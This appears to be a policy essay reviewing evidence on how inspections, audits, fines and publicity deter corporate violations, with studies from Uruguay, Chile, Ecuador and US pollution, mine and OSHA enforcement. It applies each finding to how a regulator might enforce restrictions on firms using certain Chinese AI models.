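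*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that extra inspections raised factories' compliance only slightly. Inspectors cited factories in the extra-inspection group for violations about twice as often, but the regulator was no more likely to penalise them, according to the summary that Duflo and colleagues published with their data.

The explanation is that the regulator had already been sending its inspectors mostly to the factories it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten visits a year, while half of all factories received less than one. The regulator also saved its costly penalties for extreme polluters. The random visits found fewer of these, so they usually ended in a citation that cost the factory little. In the 2014 version of their paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the extra-inspection group cost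 a factory about half as much as a normal one. They later used a model of the regulator's choices to simulate other policies. In those simulations, the visits that officials chose themselves cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

The regulator chose well despite having poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would cut emissions further. This is supported by another part of the project, in which factories that had to undergo improved audits had lower pollution after two years, 3ie reports.

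Suppose 60 of 1,000 firms run a restricted AI model and an agency has the staff to inspect 100. If it chooses at random, it should expect to find six of the 60. It could find many more if it had a cloud host's customer list. But when firms run the model on their own servers, officials may have nothing like the visible smoke or neighbours' complaints that point to a polluting factory. Letting officials choose which firms to inspect would then work little better than choosing at random.

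### What Uruguayan firms did with the odds

A tax authority can change firms' beliefs about their audit risk without doing more audits. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Uruguay's tax authority sent certified letters in August 2015 that reached 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. About 2,000 firms received a routine letter. Another 10,272 received the same letter with an added paragraph giving the chance that the authority would audit them within three years and the typical fine as a percentage of the tax evaded.

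Firms whose letter included the extra paragraph paid 7.0% more value added tax (VAT) over the following year than firms that received the routine letter. In the second year the difference was half as large and no longer statistically significant. Some of the effect may have come from receiving any pointed message from the tax office, because firms whose letter described the schools and police cars that unpaid taxes could have bought also paid 5.1% more in the first year, though nothing extra in the second.

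The design also tested whether firms weigh the expected penalty, p × F, as the economic theory assumes. The authority calculated each firm's figures from a random sample of 50 similar firms, so firms of the same size received different numbers. The stated chance of an audit ranged from 2% to 25%, and the stated fine from 15% to 68%. Firms given high figures paid no more than firms given low ones. When the researchers fitted the standard theory to Uruguay's evasion rate, it implied that raising the chance of an audit by one percentage point should raise payments by about 4.5%. Their data rule out an increase of more than about 0.4%.

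Nine months later, the researchers surveyed some of the firms. Those that had received no audit figures put their chance of an audit at 41% on average, when the true figure was about 12%. Those that had received the figures put it at 35%. The letter had therefore lowered firms' estimate of the risk while raising their payments. Only about a quarter of the invited firms answered, so the averages are rough, but both are far above the true figure.

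Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the mention of an audit frightened owners into paying, whatever the odds of being audited. Scholz's account of busy managers, who attend to whatever problem is most pressing, could also explain the result, because an official letter about audits makes tax pressing for a while.

A separate test gives weaker evidence that firms ignore the odds of an audit. The tax authority told 4,048 high-risk firms that they had either a 25% or a 50% chance of being audited in the following year. Firms told 50% paid an estimated 5% or so more VAT than those told 25%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out a modest response to an explicit threat.

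An agency enforcing a rule on AI models might make firms similarly cautious for a year by sending them letters, even if it had few inspectors, but it would need to know where to send them. Uruguay's authority had a file on every recipient, and the firms had been registered with it for 15 years on average.

### Certainty against severity in the laboratory

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2012), a laboratory experiment, found that raising the fine deterred people more than raising the chance of having to pay it, when both changes added the same amount to the expected penalty. The theory predicts this result for risk-averse people. Friesen noted in the 2009 working paper that the result conflicts with studies of actual crime. Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, called the evidence on whether certainty or severity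 deters more mixed.

Participants in such experiments, usually students, are in effect choosing whether to accept a lottery with known odds. Bergolo and colleagues point out that people who play tax games in laboratories have typically never paid tax and have less than $10 at stake, whereas the Uruguayan firms paid an average of $11,800 a year. A firm deciding whether to obey a rule on AI models would have to guess the odds of being caught. It could also lower them by hiding its use of the model, which a student in a laboratory usually cannot do. A start-up with too few assets to pay a larger fine would also have little reason to fear one.

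The Uruguayan firms did not respond to the size of the fine in their letters either, even though a fine is easier to look up than the chance of an inspection. In the survey, their average guess at the fine for evasion was 30.5%, almost exactly right, while their guess at the chance of an audit was more than three times too high.

*Enforcement and Deterrence with Certain Detection* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on limits to outdoor watering in Fresno, California. The city randomly assigned households to different levels of fine and to enforcement by either inspectors or smart water meters that detected violations automatically. Under automated enforcement, it punished violations more than 100 times as often, yet violations fell by only 17% and water use by 3%. Households may respond less carefully than companies with lawyers, but the result suggests that firms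 might keep using a restricted model even if a regulator could detect it, when the penalty is small compared with the convenience.

### Sales with and without a record in Chile

In Chile, the effect of an audit warning depended on whether someone else held a record of the sale. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, ran two experiments with the country's tax authority. In the larger one, the authority warned about 102,000 randomly chosen firms by letter, most of them in December 2008, that it had selected them for analysis and might summon them for an audit if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. The warned firms' median VAT payment rose by about 12% at first, but the effect faded to nothing after about 15 months. Firms that received a letter about the authority's website did not pay more, so the rise came from the warning and not from simply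 getting a letter.

Pomeranz then looked at which sales the firms had begun to report. A business customer has a reason to ask for a receipt, because it can deduct the VAT on its purchases, and the sale is then recorded in its books as well as the seller's. A shopper has no such reason. Among firms that sold to both kinds of customer, the warning increased the share that reported more consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.3 percentage points. For sales to other businesses, the increase was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pomeranz infers that firms were already reporting those sales more honestly, because they could be caught through their customers' books.

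When a firm uses an AI model through a host, the host has a billing record that an investigator could compare with the firm's account, much as in a sale between businesses. A firm that runs the model itself is more like a shop selling to a passer-by, who keeps no such record. In Chile the warning worked on exactly those unrecorded sales, although Pomeranz notes that an audit typically can't establish how much a shop has hidden by not issuing receipts. Firms may therefore respond to a warning even where an inspector would find little, at least until they learn that.

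The second experiment tested whether the effect spread to other firms. The authority chose 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and told half of them that an audit was coming. It then used the audits to find out whom they traded with. Because of delays and a large earthquake, it audited only about 27% of the firms, but the records still identified 2,829 trading partners. The warned firms' suppliers became 4.3 percentage points more likely to pay more VAT than in the previous year, while the warned firms' customers showed no increase. A firm expecting an audit has reason to record its purchases, and its suppliers must then declare the sales.

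The same pressure could move up the AI supply chain. A law firm that expected questions about its software would ask the vendor which model it was using, and the vendor would have to answer or lose the customer. This would work only if buyers had something to fear, so it would fail under a rule that punished only vendors.

### One corrected figure and another out of sight in Ecuador

A campaign by Ecuador's tax authority shows in unusual detail what firms do when an authority can check one part of their conduct but not another. The campaign was not an experiment, because the tax authority did not choose firms at random.

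Companies there pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. The tax authority estimated each company's revenue from reports by its customers, card companies, banks and customs. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that 24% of returns declared less revenue than these reports showed. In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices asking companies to correct their returns for 2008 to 2010. The notices about 2009 and 2010 returns also gave the authority's revenue estimate.

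| Tax year | Notices | Notice gave the calculated revenue | Share of firms that amended | Revenue added per dollar missing | Costs added per dollar of new revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,136 | No | 19% | $0.36 | $0.94 |
| 2009 | 2,221 | Yes | 11% | $0.92 | $1.03 |
| 2010 | 2,636 | Yes | 16% | $0.93 | $0.99 |

The last two columns cover only the firms that raised their reported revenue. Most firms did nothing. Some emails never arrived, but firms also had little to fear, because the authority could prosecute them for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it could not afford to do. So p was low even though the authority had detected the discrepancy.

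Firms that did respond corrected what the authority could see. When the notice gave a revenue figure, more than a third of amending firms declared exactly that amount. When it gave no figure, firms admitted to much less unreported revenue. Both groups raised their declared costs almost as much as their revenue, adding 96 cents of costs for each extra dollar of revenue over the three years combined. The average amending firm declared $86,036 more revenue and $80,184 more costs, and owed $1,851 more tax. Carrillo and colleagues calculate that tax receipts would have risen by about $23 million if the amending firms had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else. The notices actually brought in about $2 million.

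The researchers doubt that most cases arose because firms forgot a batch of transactions and later added both the revenue and the genuine costs. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and over half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000. Firms also tended to add costs that were hard to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". The authority could have disproved these costs only with the expensive in-person audits that the notices were meant to replace.

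The researchers had no randomised control group, so they compared each firm's return before and after its notice and assumed the firm would not have amended it otherwise. That is reasonable, since fewer than 1% of firms without a notice amended their returns. But the authority had picked firms with large discrepancies, so the results may not hold for firms with small ones.

For AI models, the counterpart to declared revenue is a firm's account with a router or cloud host. If an agency wrote to a firm about Kimi K3 charges on such an account, the charges would probably stop, whether the firm switched to another model or kept using Kimi K3 in secret.

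Ecuador's tax authority did better when it targeted false costs directly. Some companies were buying receipts from "ghost firms", which existed only to issue fake invoices. Officials used audits, whistle-blowers and tax records to identify 811 of these firms, according to *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023). In 2016 the authority began telling more than 1,500 of their customers to file new returns without the fake deductions. Many firms again ignored the notice, but those that responded raised their reported income tax by $20.6 million within three months, or more than $44,000 each on average. This study also compared returns before and after the notices, with no random assignment.

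Sending the notices cost almost nothing once the authority had its list of ghost firms. Compiling the list was harder, and officials could do it only because every deduction named a supplier. The same method wouldn't identify a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines, because it has no supplier to name.

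## Regulatory records: inspections and fines compared

Agencies rarely choose at random which companies to fine, so most of what researchers know about corporate penalties comes from the agencies' own records of inspections, fines and violations. These records cover more firms and more years than the experiments do. Researchers can also use them to study general deterrence by examining how every plant in a state behaves after the regulator fines one of them. But regulators tend to inspect where they expect violations, so the firms they inspect and fine often broke more rules to begin with. A simple comparison with other firms can therefore make enforcement look useless or even harmful.

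### What the studies show on average

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic attempt to pool this evidence. The review, written for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy research, found 265 eligible studies of how laws, penalties and regulation affect corporate offending. Almost half of the results it used concerned pollution, and about 30% concerned financial offences such as price-fixing.

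The reviewers converted each result into an effect size, a number without units, so that they could average studies of outcomes as different as oil spills and bribery. For studies that compared two groups, such as firms under a law and firms outside it, they used d, the difference between the groups' average offending divided by the spread of offending within them. For studies that measured enforcement on a scale, such as the number of inspections, they used the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. In both cases, a positive number means that more enforcement went with less offending.

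The table gives their results for companies. A p-value is the chance of getting an average at least this far from zero if enforcement had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is unrelated to p, the certainty of punishment. Studies "at one time" compare different firms, while studies "over time" follow the same firms for several years.

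| Intervention | Type of study | Results averaged | Average effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | At one time | 5 | d = 0.021 | 0.054 |
| Punitive sanctions | At one time | 10 | r = 0.083 | 0.110 |
| Punitive sanctions | At one time | 5 | d = 0.204 | 0.758 |
| Punitive sanctions | Over time | 2 | r = −0.053 | 0.12 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | At one time | 8 | d = 0.871 | below 0.001 |
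| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | At one time | 18 | r = −0.061 | 0.310 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Over time | 4 | r = −0.169 | 0.449 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Over time | 2 | d = 0.48 | 0.276 |
| Several measures combined | At one time | 6 | r = 0.114 | 0.029 |

An r of 0.083 means that differences in punishment account for less than 1% of the differences in offending between firms. The true figure could plausibly lie between −0.02 and 0.18, so the studies are compatible with either no deterrence or a modest amount.

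The results for regulatory policy conflict. A d of 0.871 is large, since it means about 81% of the firms in the other group would offend more than the average firm in the regulated group. It corresponds to an r of roughly 0.40, yet the 18 studies that used r averaged slightly below zero. Simpson and colleagues suggest that heavy regulation may provoke some firms into defiance, but they call this conjecture. A simpler explanation is that agencies may inspect likely violators more often. Inspections would then rise with violations, even if every inspection did some good.

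Only four of the review's 25 averages, which also cover individuals and geographical areas, were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one. Less careful research tended to find more deterrence. Effects were larger in studies without an experimental design and in studies of punishment that did not control for other influences. In most comparisons, older studies had larger effects than newer ones. Effects were also generally larger when researchers asked people about their own conduct than when they used official records. The reviewers judged the evidence inconclusive.

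Two years later the same group narrowed its analysis to 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and only in some types of study. Combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The researchers recommended regular inspections together with advice or cooperation. A partial restriction on AI models that combined host audits, a published list of covered models and fines would fit this approach better than a ban with a large penalty. However, the studies of combined measures in the 2014 review compared different firms at one time, so it is hard to tell whether the measures caused the difference.

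The US Justice Department's online register of crime policies, CrimeSolutions, rates corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective", which is harsher than the review it relies on. For regulatory policy, the register cites the 18 studies with an average effect near zero but omits the eight with a large effect, as well as the combined measures. The lack of a consistent effect in a mixed set of studies does not show that enforcement does nothing.

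The evidence has not become much clearer since. A chapter also titled *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), which draws heavily on the meta-analysis, finds that new laws alone are ineffective and that fines seem to work only briefly and only when they are very high. In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) planned a full update of the Campbell review to cover studies published after 2011. They hoped to finish it by August 2021, but no completed version seems to have appeared. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, still cite the 2016 article as the main work on deterring corporate crime.

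Averages across such different offences don't show when punishment works. Two single-industry studies are more informative, although their findings on whether fines matter seem at first to conflict.

### A fine on one paper mill

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined federal records on 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges every month, and employees who deliberately falsified a report risked jail. The mills exceeded their limits on two common pollutants 423 times. Regulators responded with only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000. They also took 44 formal actions without a fine, such as administrative orders. The average mill received about one inspection a year.

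The two economists estimated each mill's monthly chance of breaking its limit. They allowed that chance to depend on whether the regulator had recently fined that mill and whether it had fined any mill in the same state. Then they compared the model's predictions with and without each fine. One additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds over the following year.

Almost all of this effect was general deterrence. The response shared by all mills in the state accounted for a 64% drop in violations. Adding the fined mill's extra response, which was not statistically significant, raised the figure to 67%. Earlier studies had looked only at the punished plant, so they would have missed most of the benefit. In the second year, the shared reduction was about 27%.

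Mills reacted much more to whether there was a fine than to its size. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by only 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would prevent about 7% of violations. But some fine seems to have been necessary to deter violations, because the 44 formal actions without one had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on their neighbours.

An additional inspection also reduced violations, but by less than an additional fine, and the benefit had largely disappeared by the second year. In the raw data, mills that had recently received more inspections had more violations. The reduction appeared only after Shimshack and Ward accounted for regulators' tendency to inspect mills that were likely to offend. The same tendency could explain the negative averages for regulatory policy in the Campbell review.

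A two-thirds reduction from one fine is surprisingly large, and the estimate rests on 24 fines by eight authorities. A regulator might also impose a fine after an unusually bad spell, when violations were about to fall anyway. The timing makes this error somewhat less likely, because unexplained bad spells at a mill lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

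Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to learning. A mill does not know how strict its regulator is, so it watches what happens to other mills. It raises its estimate of the expected penalty after a nearby fine and may lower it when violations go unpunished. If a government banned some AI models and then punished nobody for two years, firms would learn that the ban did not matter.

### Higher fines before more inspections in American mines

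After an accident killed 12 miners in West Virginia in January 2006, Congress ordered higher penalties for breaking mine safety rules. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that the changes would take effect in late April 2007, with fines of up to $220,000 for flagrant violations that caused injury or death. In October 2007, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) began a separate drive to increase inspections.

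The two changes came months apart, so researchers could look for the effect of each. *Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022) used industry data from 2004 to 2009 and found that mines did not become safer when only the penalties rose, but had significantly fewer accidents once inspections also increased.

The additional inspections came after fines had already risen, so this result is weaker evidence for certainty over severity than it appears. Suppose a mine has a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, which makes its expected penalty $100. Doubling the fine adds $100. Then doubling the chance of a fine through more inspections adds $200, twice as much as it would have added at the old fine. The study therefore shows that more inspections worked at the new penalties, but it cannot show whether they would have worked at the old ones.

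The higher fines had also been in force for only about half a year when inspections began to rise, so some mines may not yet have received a penalty under the new scale or changed their practices in response. More frequent inspections also find and correct more hazards, which prevents accidents even at mines where the threat of penalties has no effect. Gmeiner and Gmeiner tried to isolate the effect of the threat, but it is hard to separate from the effect of correcting hazards when the outcome measured is accidents.

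### Detection and willingness to punish

The paper mills and the mines look more alike once the certainty of punishment is split into two parts:

p = chance that the agency detects the violation × chance that it then imposes a penalty.

Monthly reports made violations at the paper mills very likely to be detected, but regulators issued roughly one fine for every 18 violations. A fine on one mill showed neighbouring mills that the regulator was willing to act, so they saw a fine as more likely if their own violations were detected.

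Mine safety law makes punishment more certain. According to MSHA, inspectors must cite every violation they observe, and every citation carries a civil penalty. The main uncertainty is whether an inspector will be there to see the violation, and more inspections directly reduce that uncertainty. The rule is less automatic in practice. A retired MSHA manager told Insurance Journal that inspectors were under pressure not to issue serious citations because companies could call the agency and complain.

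In both industries, enforcement worked when it strengthened whichever was weaker, detection or the willingness to punish. For an AI host, the weaker one would probably be willingness to punish, because customers can see which models it offers and regulators could ask for its records. For a firm running downloaded weights on its own servers, the weaker one is detection. If an agency discovered only 1% of such firms in a year, fining every firm it discovered would still leave the chance of punishment that year at 1%.

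A well-publicised fine could raise the self-hosting firm's estimate of p, but the effect would depend on how the agency had caught the offender. If an employee had informed on the company, other managers would have reason to worry that their own staff might do the same. If the evidence came from a router's billing records, firms might instead learn to avoid detection by not using routers. Paper mills had much less scope for this, because they could not move their wastewater out of the reporting system.

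### Publicity

Firms can learn from a neighbour's punishment only if they hear about it. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, measured the effect of publicity. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a fixed amount. Workplaces just above and just below that amount were otherwise similar, so Johnson compared what happened at other workplaces around them. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

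Johnson's result strengthens the case that penalising one firm can deter others, and it suggests that an agency with a small staff should publicise its penalties widely. It gives less support to the administration's idea of making firms disclose their use of Chinese models, because OSHA publicised proven breaches that endangered workers, whereas using Qwen is lawful for most companies. Some, such as Thomson Reuters and Hugging Face, have publicised their use of Chinese models or derivatives. Disclosure might still embarrass a bank or a defence supplier, but a software start-up might treat it as a way to show that it keeps costs low.

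### Fines that match the cost of compliance

A single fine cannot suit every firm, because some gain much more from a violation than others. Watson's *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (2025) examines how OSHA's penalties vary with the hazard. The average fine is $12 per worker for lead violations, where protecting workers often requires little more than cleaning contaminated clothing, and $6,500 per worker for violations involving methylene chloride, a solvent that can require expensive air filtration and monitoring.

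Watson's model adds a detail to the economic inequality. A firm that OSHA catches must pay the fine and also fix the hazard, so it loses the gain from breaking the rule. If G is the yearly gain from the violation, the smallest fine that deters a firm is

F = G × (1 − p) / p.

(The paper prints the fraction involving p upside down, but this version follows from its own inequality.) Deterring a firm that gains $0.7 million from a restricted model and faces a 2% chance of punishment would take a fine of $34.3 million if the firm also had to stop using the model, and $35 million if it could keep using it after paying. At a 50% chance, the order to stop cuts the required fine from $1.4 million to $0.7 million. Ordering a firm to stop therefore adds much to the deterrent effect of a fine only when the agency catches a large share of violators.

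Watson also linked surprise OSHA inspections to confidential census data and compared fined plants with similar plants that inspectors visited but did not fine. Relative to the unfined plants, those with fines under $100 per worker grew their employment by about 5% and were about half as likely to close. Plants with higher fines lost about 1% of their jobs and were about 70% more likely to close. Watson suggests that managers sometimes overlook safety improvements that would pay for themselves, so enforcement can help their plants, while high fines tend to accompany changes that are expensive for the plant. The comparison assumes that fined and unfined plants would otherwise have developed alike, which is less plausible for plants with the most serious hazards.

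Enforcing restrictions on AI models would affect firms very differently. A company that had never tried a lawful substitute might find that one served it equally well, while a start-up whose prices depended on a cheap Chinese model might close. A regulator could scale a fine to a firm's gain by multiplying the tokens it used by the difference in price between the restricted model and a lawful one. The regulator could get the number of tokens from a cloud host's bills, but for a self-hosting firm it would have to rely on usage logs that the firm controls, if it kept any.

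### Does certainty matter more than severity for firms?

Criminologists often state as a general rule that the risk of getting caught deters more than the harshness of the punishment. A standard source is Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, which reached this conclusion mainly from research on individual offenders, including studies of police presence and longer prison sentences.

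Studies of the severity of punishment and studies of its certainty both apply poorly to companies. American prison sentences are already long, so another year, served far in the future, may add little deterrence. But many corporate fines are tiny compared with the gain from an offence, and raising a fine from $5,000 to $5 million is a much larger change than adding a year to a 20-year sentence. As for certainty, a police officer on a street corner can watch potential offenders and be seen by them, whereas an agency has no equivalent way to patrol private servers.

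The records on firms partly support the rule that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. Paper mills responded strongly when the regulator fined someone, but doubling the fine added little. In mines, higher penalties brought no improvement until inspections increased. Firms in Uruguay paid the same tax whether the tax authority mentioned a high fine or a low one, but the stated odds of an audit made no difference either.

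Other findings show that certainty is not enough without a real penalty. The Canadian Institute for Work & Health reviewed 43 studies of workplace safety policy. According to a summary by AWCBC, the association of Canada's workers' compensation boards, the review found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to penalties and do not when they don't. Watson cites an earlier study in which inspections that ended in higher fines were followed by larger safety gains. The 2021 chapter's finding that fines work only when they are very high also suggests that severity matters.

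AWCBC concludes that specific deterrence is much more effective than general deterrence, the reverse of what Shimshack and Ward found. But AWCBC uses "general deterrence" to mean the mere possibility of an inspection, whereas the paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study reacted to news of an actual fine. A company might ignore the possibility of an inspection but still take notice when an agency fines a competitor.

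The Campbell review cannot settle how inspections and fines compare, because its categories do not correspond to certainty and severity. Its "punitive sanctions" category combines how often firms are punished with how harshly, and its "regulatory policy" category includes agency budgets and deregulation as well as inspections. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* interprets the review as finding that the evidence on inspection frequency, and therefore on certainty, is too mixed for clear conclusions.

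The evidence therefore supports a narrower rule for firms than the general one. To be deterred, a firm has to believe that the agency will act and that the result will cost it money. Once a penalty is large enough to hurt, making it more likely appears to deter firms more than making it larger. This second claim warrants only moderate confidence because it rests heavily on 24 fines in one industry and one pair of reforms in another. It also assumes that the agency can make penalties more likely. A regulator that cannot find self-hosted models may only be able to raise fines, and the evidence from mines suggests that this might have no effect.

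### Accidents, decisions and missing records

Workplace injuries depend partly on luck and partly on training, equipment and attention. Companies do not choose most of them, so a fine may work by making managers more careful. Pollution discharges are closer to deliberate choices. Shimshack and Ward consider truly accidental violations unusual at well-maintained mills, but they still attribute violations partly to maintenance and attentiveness. Inspectors can also help by pointing out faults that are easy to fix.

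Companies that run Kimi K3 on their own servers do so deliberately, so an inspector would rarely tell them anything they did not know. An inspector could still inform a firm that does not know its software runs on a restricted model. Part of the measured effect of inspections comes from better maintenance and more attention, and that part would be missing for deliberate users.

Deliberate violators may also respond by hiding their violations. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by comparing the emissions mills reported in months with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference. No such check exists for AI models, so a fall in recorded violations after a large fine might reflect either substitution or concealed use.

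Past records also help agencies choose which firms to inspect. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time and found that some offend repeatedly, many offend occasionally and others never do. A regulator with records of past offences can concentrate on the repeat offenders, but one enforcing a new rule on AI models would start without such records. Kluin and colleagues also warn that too much oversight might push firms into defiance if managers see it as unfair. The evidence for this is thin, but the risk would be greatest for a rule that many technology companies had publicly opposed.

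The paper-mill findings would transfer best to cloud hosts and routers. A regulator could list these companies and require each to report every month which models it had served and to whom, with criminal penalties for employees who falsified the reports. Under those conditions, one fine might influence the whole industry. But monthly reports from firms that run their own copies would be useful only if those firms were willing to report their own violations.

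## What managers and employees say

Records of inspections and fines show what firms did, but not why. A manager might comply because of the fine, out of a sense of duty, or for fear of what colleagues and customers would say. Researchers can ask about these motives in a survey. They can also give managers a hypothetical case with exact odds of a fine and then change the odds, which no regulator can do with a real firm. But managers' answers describe only what they say they would do, and they have reason to present themselves as law-abiding. The main academic surveys of this kind concern pollution, nursing care and corporate crime, so they apply to AI models only by analogy.

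### Paying $10,000 to avoid a $900 risk

Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, surveyed American chemical plants subject to wastewater limits under the Clean Water Act. They contacted 1,003 plants in 2002 and 2003, and 267 took part. They first approached the person who signed each plant's discharge reports, so most answers probably came from people who dealt with the rule every month.

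Respondents imagined that better maintenance would cost their plant $10,000 a year and cut its chance of exceeding its limit and paying a $10,000 fine from 10% to 1%. They said what their plant would do, were told that the regulator had fined it regardless of their choice, and then faced the same choice for a second year. In two further scenarios they made the second-year choice again, once with a larger fine and once with a higher chance of a fine. The economists assigned the new fine or probability at random from four values.

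| Scenario | Chance of a fine without maintenance | Size of fine | Expected fines that maintenance avoids | Plants choosing maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | $10,000 | $900 | 87% |
| Second year, after a fine | 10% | $10,000 | $900 | 92% |
| Larger fine | 10% | $20,000 to $200,000 | $1,800 to $18,000 | 97% |
| Likelier fine | 20% to 99% | $10,000 | $1,900 to $9,800 | 97% |

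Eighty-two percent of respondents chose maintenance every time, although it saved more in expected fines than it cost only for the quarter of respondents who drew the $200,000 fine. When the fine was $10,000, skipping maintenance could never cost a plant more than doing it.

Earnhart and Friesen concluded that plants respond equally to the likelihood and the size of a fine, so they recommended raising fines, the cheaper option, before adding inspections. But so many plants chose maintenance from the start that few could switch to it. In each of the two later scenarios, 14 of the 19 plants that had previously refused maintenance switched to it, while two or three moved the other way. The statistical test could not distinguish the two effects, but with so few plants changing their answers, it could easily have missed a real difference.

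The second-year result is harder to explain with the economic theory. The odds and the fine had not changed, yet 20 plants switched to maintenance after the imaginary fine and only seven switched away from it. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that a fine draws managers' attention to the subject, much as Scholz's account of busy managers would predict.

Respondents were told to assume that a fine would bring no bad publicity, lawsuits or loss of government contracts, so these cannot easily explain why so many plants chose to overspend. Concern for the environment may explain part of it. Respondents rated this concern among their plant's environmental staff from 1 to 10, and the median was 10 at plants that chose maintenance in the first year and 8 at plants that refused. However, the same person gave both answers, so someone who wanted the plant to look good would have rated its staff highly and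 also chosen maintenance. Nearly half of respondents gave their environmental staff a 10. The industry's record partly supports their answers, since earlier studies found more than 90% of such plants within their limits in a given month.

A bank that already considers Chinese models a security risk might behave like these plants and stop using the models even if the expected penalty were far below the saving. For a start-up that sees nothing wrong with running Qwen on its own servers, the decision would depend much more on p and F.

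### When a small threat makes things worse

The threat of punishment can also weaken an existing motive to comply. A manager who complied out of duty may come to see the fine as a price, and a low one. Economists call this the crowding out of intrinsic motivation. The chemical-plant survey was not designed to detect this effect, but Earnhart and Friesen's 2014 working paper tested for it in the monthly discharge records of 406 large chemical plants from 1996 to mid-2001.

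In their model, managers get some satisfaction from complying, and this satisfaction shrinks as enforcement grows. If W is its value in money, the condition for a firm to comply becomes

p × F + E + W ≥ G,

where W falls when p or F rises. Suppose the fine is $10,000 and an agency raises the chance of paying it from 1% to 2%. The expected penalty grows by $100. If the new threat also reduces W by $500, the firm is less likely to comply than before. With a $1 million fine, the same change adds $10,000 to the expected penalty and easily outweighs the loss.

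The discharge records fit this pattern. Larger sanctions went with more pollution where sanctions were rare, and so did more frequent sanctions where they were small. When sanctions were both frequent and large, increasing either their frequency or their size reduced pollution, and frequency had the larger effect. Weak enforcement was common. In 70% of the monthly observations, more frequent sanctions against other plants in the state went with higher discharges, and in only 10% with lower ones.

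This finding needs caution because it appeared only when the economists measured certainty by counting actual sanctions. In two versions of the analysis that used inspections instead, neither certainty nor severity had a detectable effect. The economists also had no measure of motivation, so they inferred crowding out from the discharges. They offer other explanations, such as managers believing that "the storm has passed" once the regulator has fined someone else.

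The result also seems to contradict Shimshack and Ward, who found that one fine cut violations at paper mills across a state by about two-thirds. But Shimshack and Ward counted violations, while Earnhart and Friesen measured how much each plant discharged relative to its limit, and the average plant discharged less than a third of what it was allowed. Some of the added pollution may therefore have come from plants that had been far below their limits and moved somewhat closer to them.

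Crowding out would matter most among firms that avoid Chinese AI models voluntarily. If the government replaced a security warning with a rarely enforced rule carrying a $5,000 fine, some of them might conclude that the risk was not serious. The rule would also do little to persuade other firms. *The “Compliance” Trap* argues that simple deterrence often fails to build commitment to a law because it does not address whether businesses think the conduct is wrong. A regulator could not assume that technology companies opposing the restrictions thought using these models was wrong.

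### Nursing homes and the odds of being caught

Another way to test deterrence is to ask managers what risk they think they face and compare their answers with how well their organisations comply. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) did this with the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes. Braithwaite and Makkai chose nursing homes because each had only about 40 employees and a chief executive who controlled almost everything, so the chief executive's beliefs should have affected the whole organisation's conduct.

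After a series of scandals over neglected residents, the federal government introduced 31 standards of care in 1987. The researchers asked each director to suppose that a home continually failed six of them, and to estimate the chance that the government would find out, the chance of each possible sanction if the home did not improve, and how severe each sanction would be. They then compared these estimates with how inspectors and the director rated the director's own home.

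On average, directors put the chance of federal detection at 76% and the chance of then losing all federal funding at 42%. The researchers thought both estimates were unrealistically high. Homes whose directors feared detection or punishment more were hardly any more compliant. Only the perceived chance of detection by state governments, which still had some older powers over the homes, was consistently linked to compliance. The correlation was about 0.1, so it accounted for roughly 1% of the differences in compliance between homes. The link disappeared when the researchers analysed all the sanctions together. The perceived severity of the sanctions did not help explain compliance.

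Braithwaite and Makkai then looked for groups in which deterrence might work better. They examined directors who owned their nursing homes, directors of for-profit homes, directors who had thought about the legal consequences, and those who cared little for the standards. None of these groups responded noticeably more to the threat. Homes whose directors believed the standards were desirable and practical did get slightly better ratings from inspectors.

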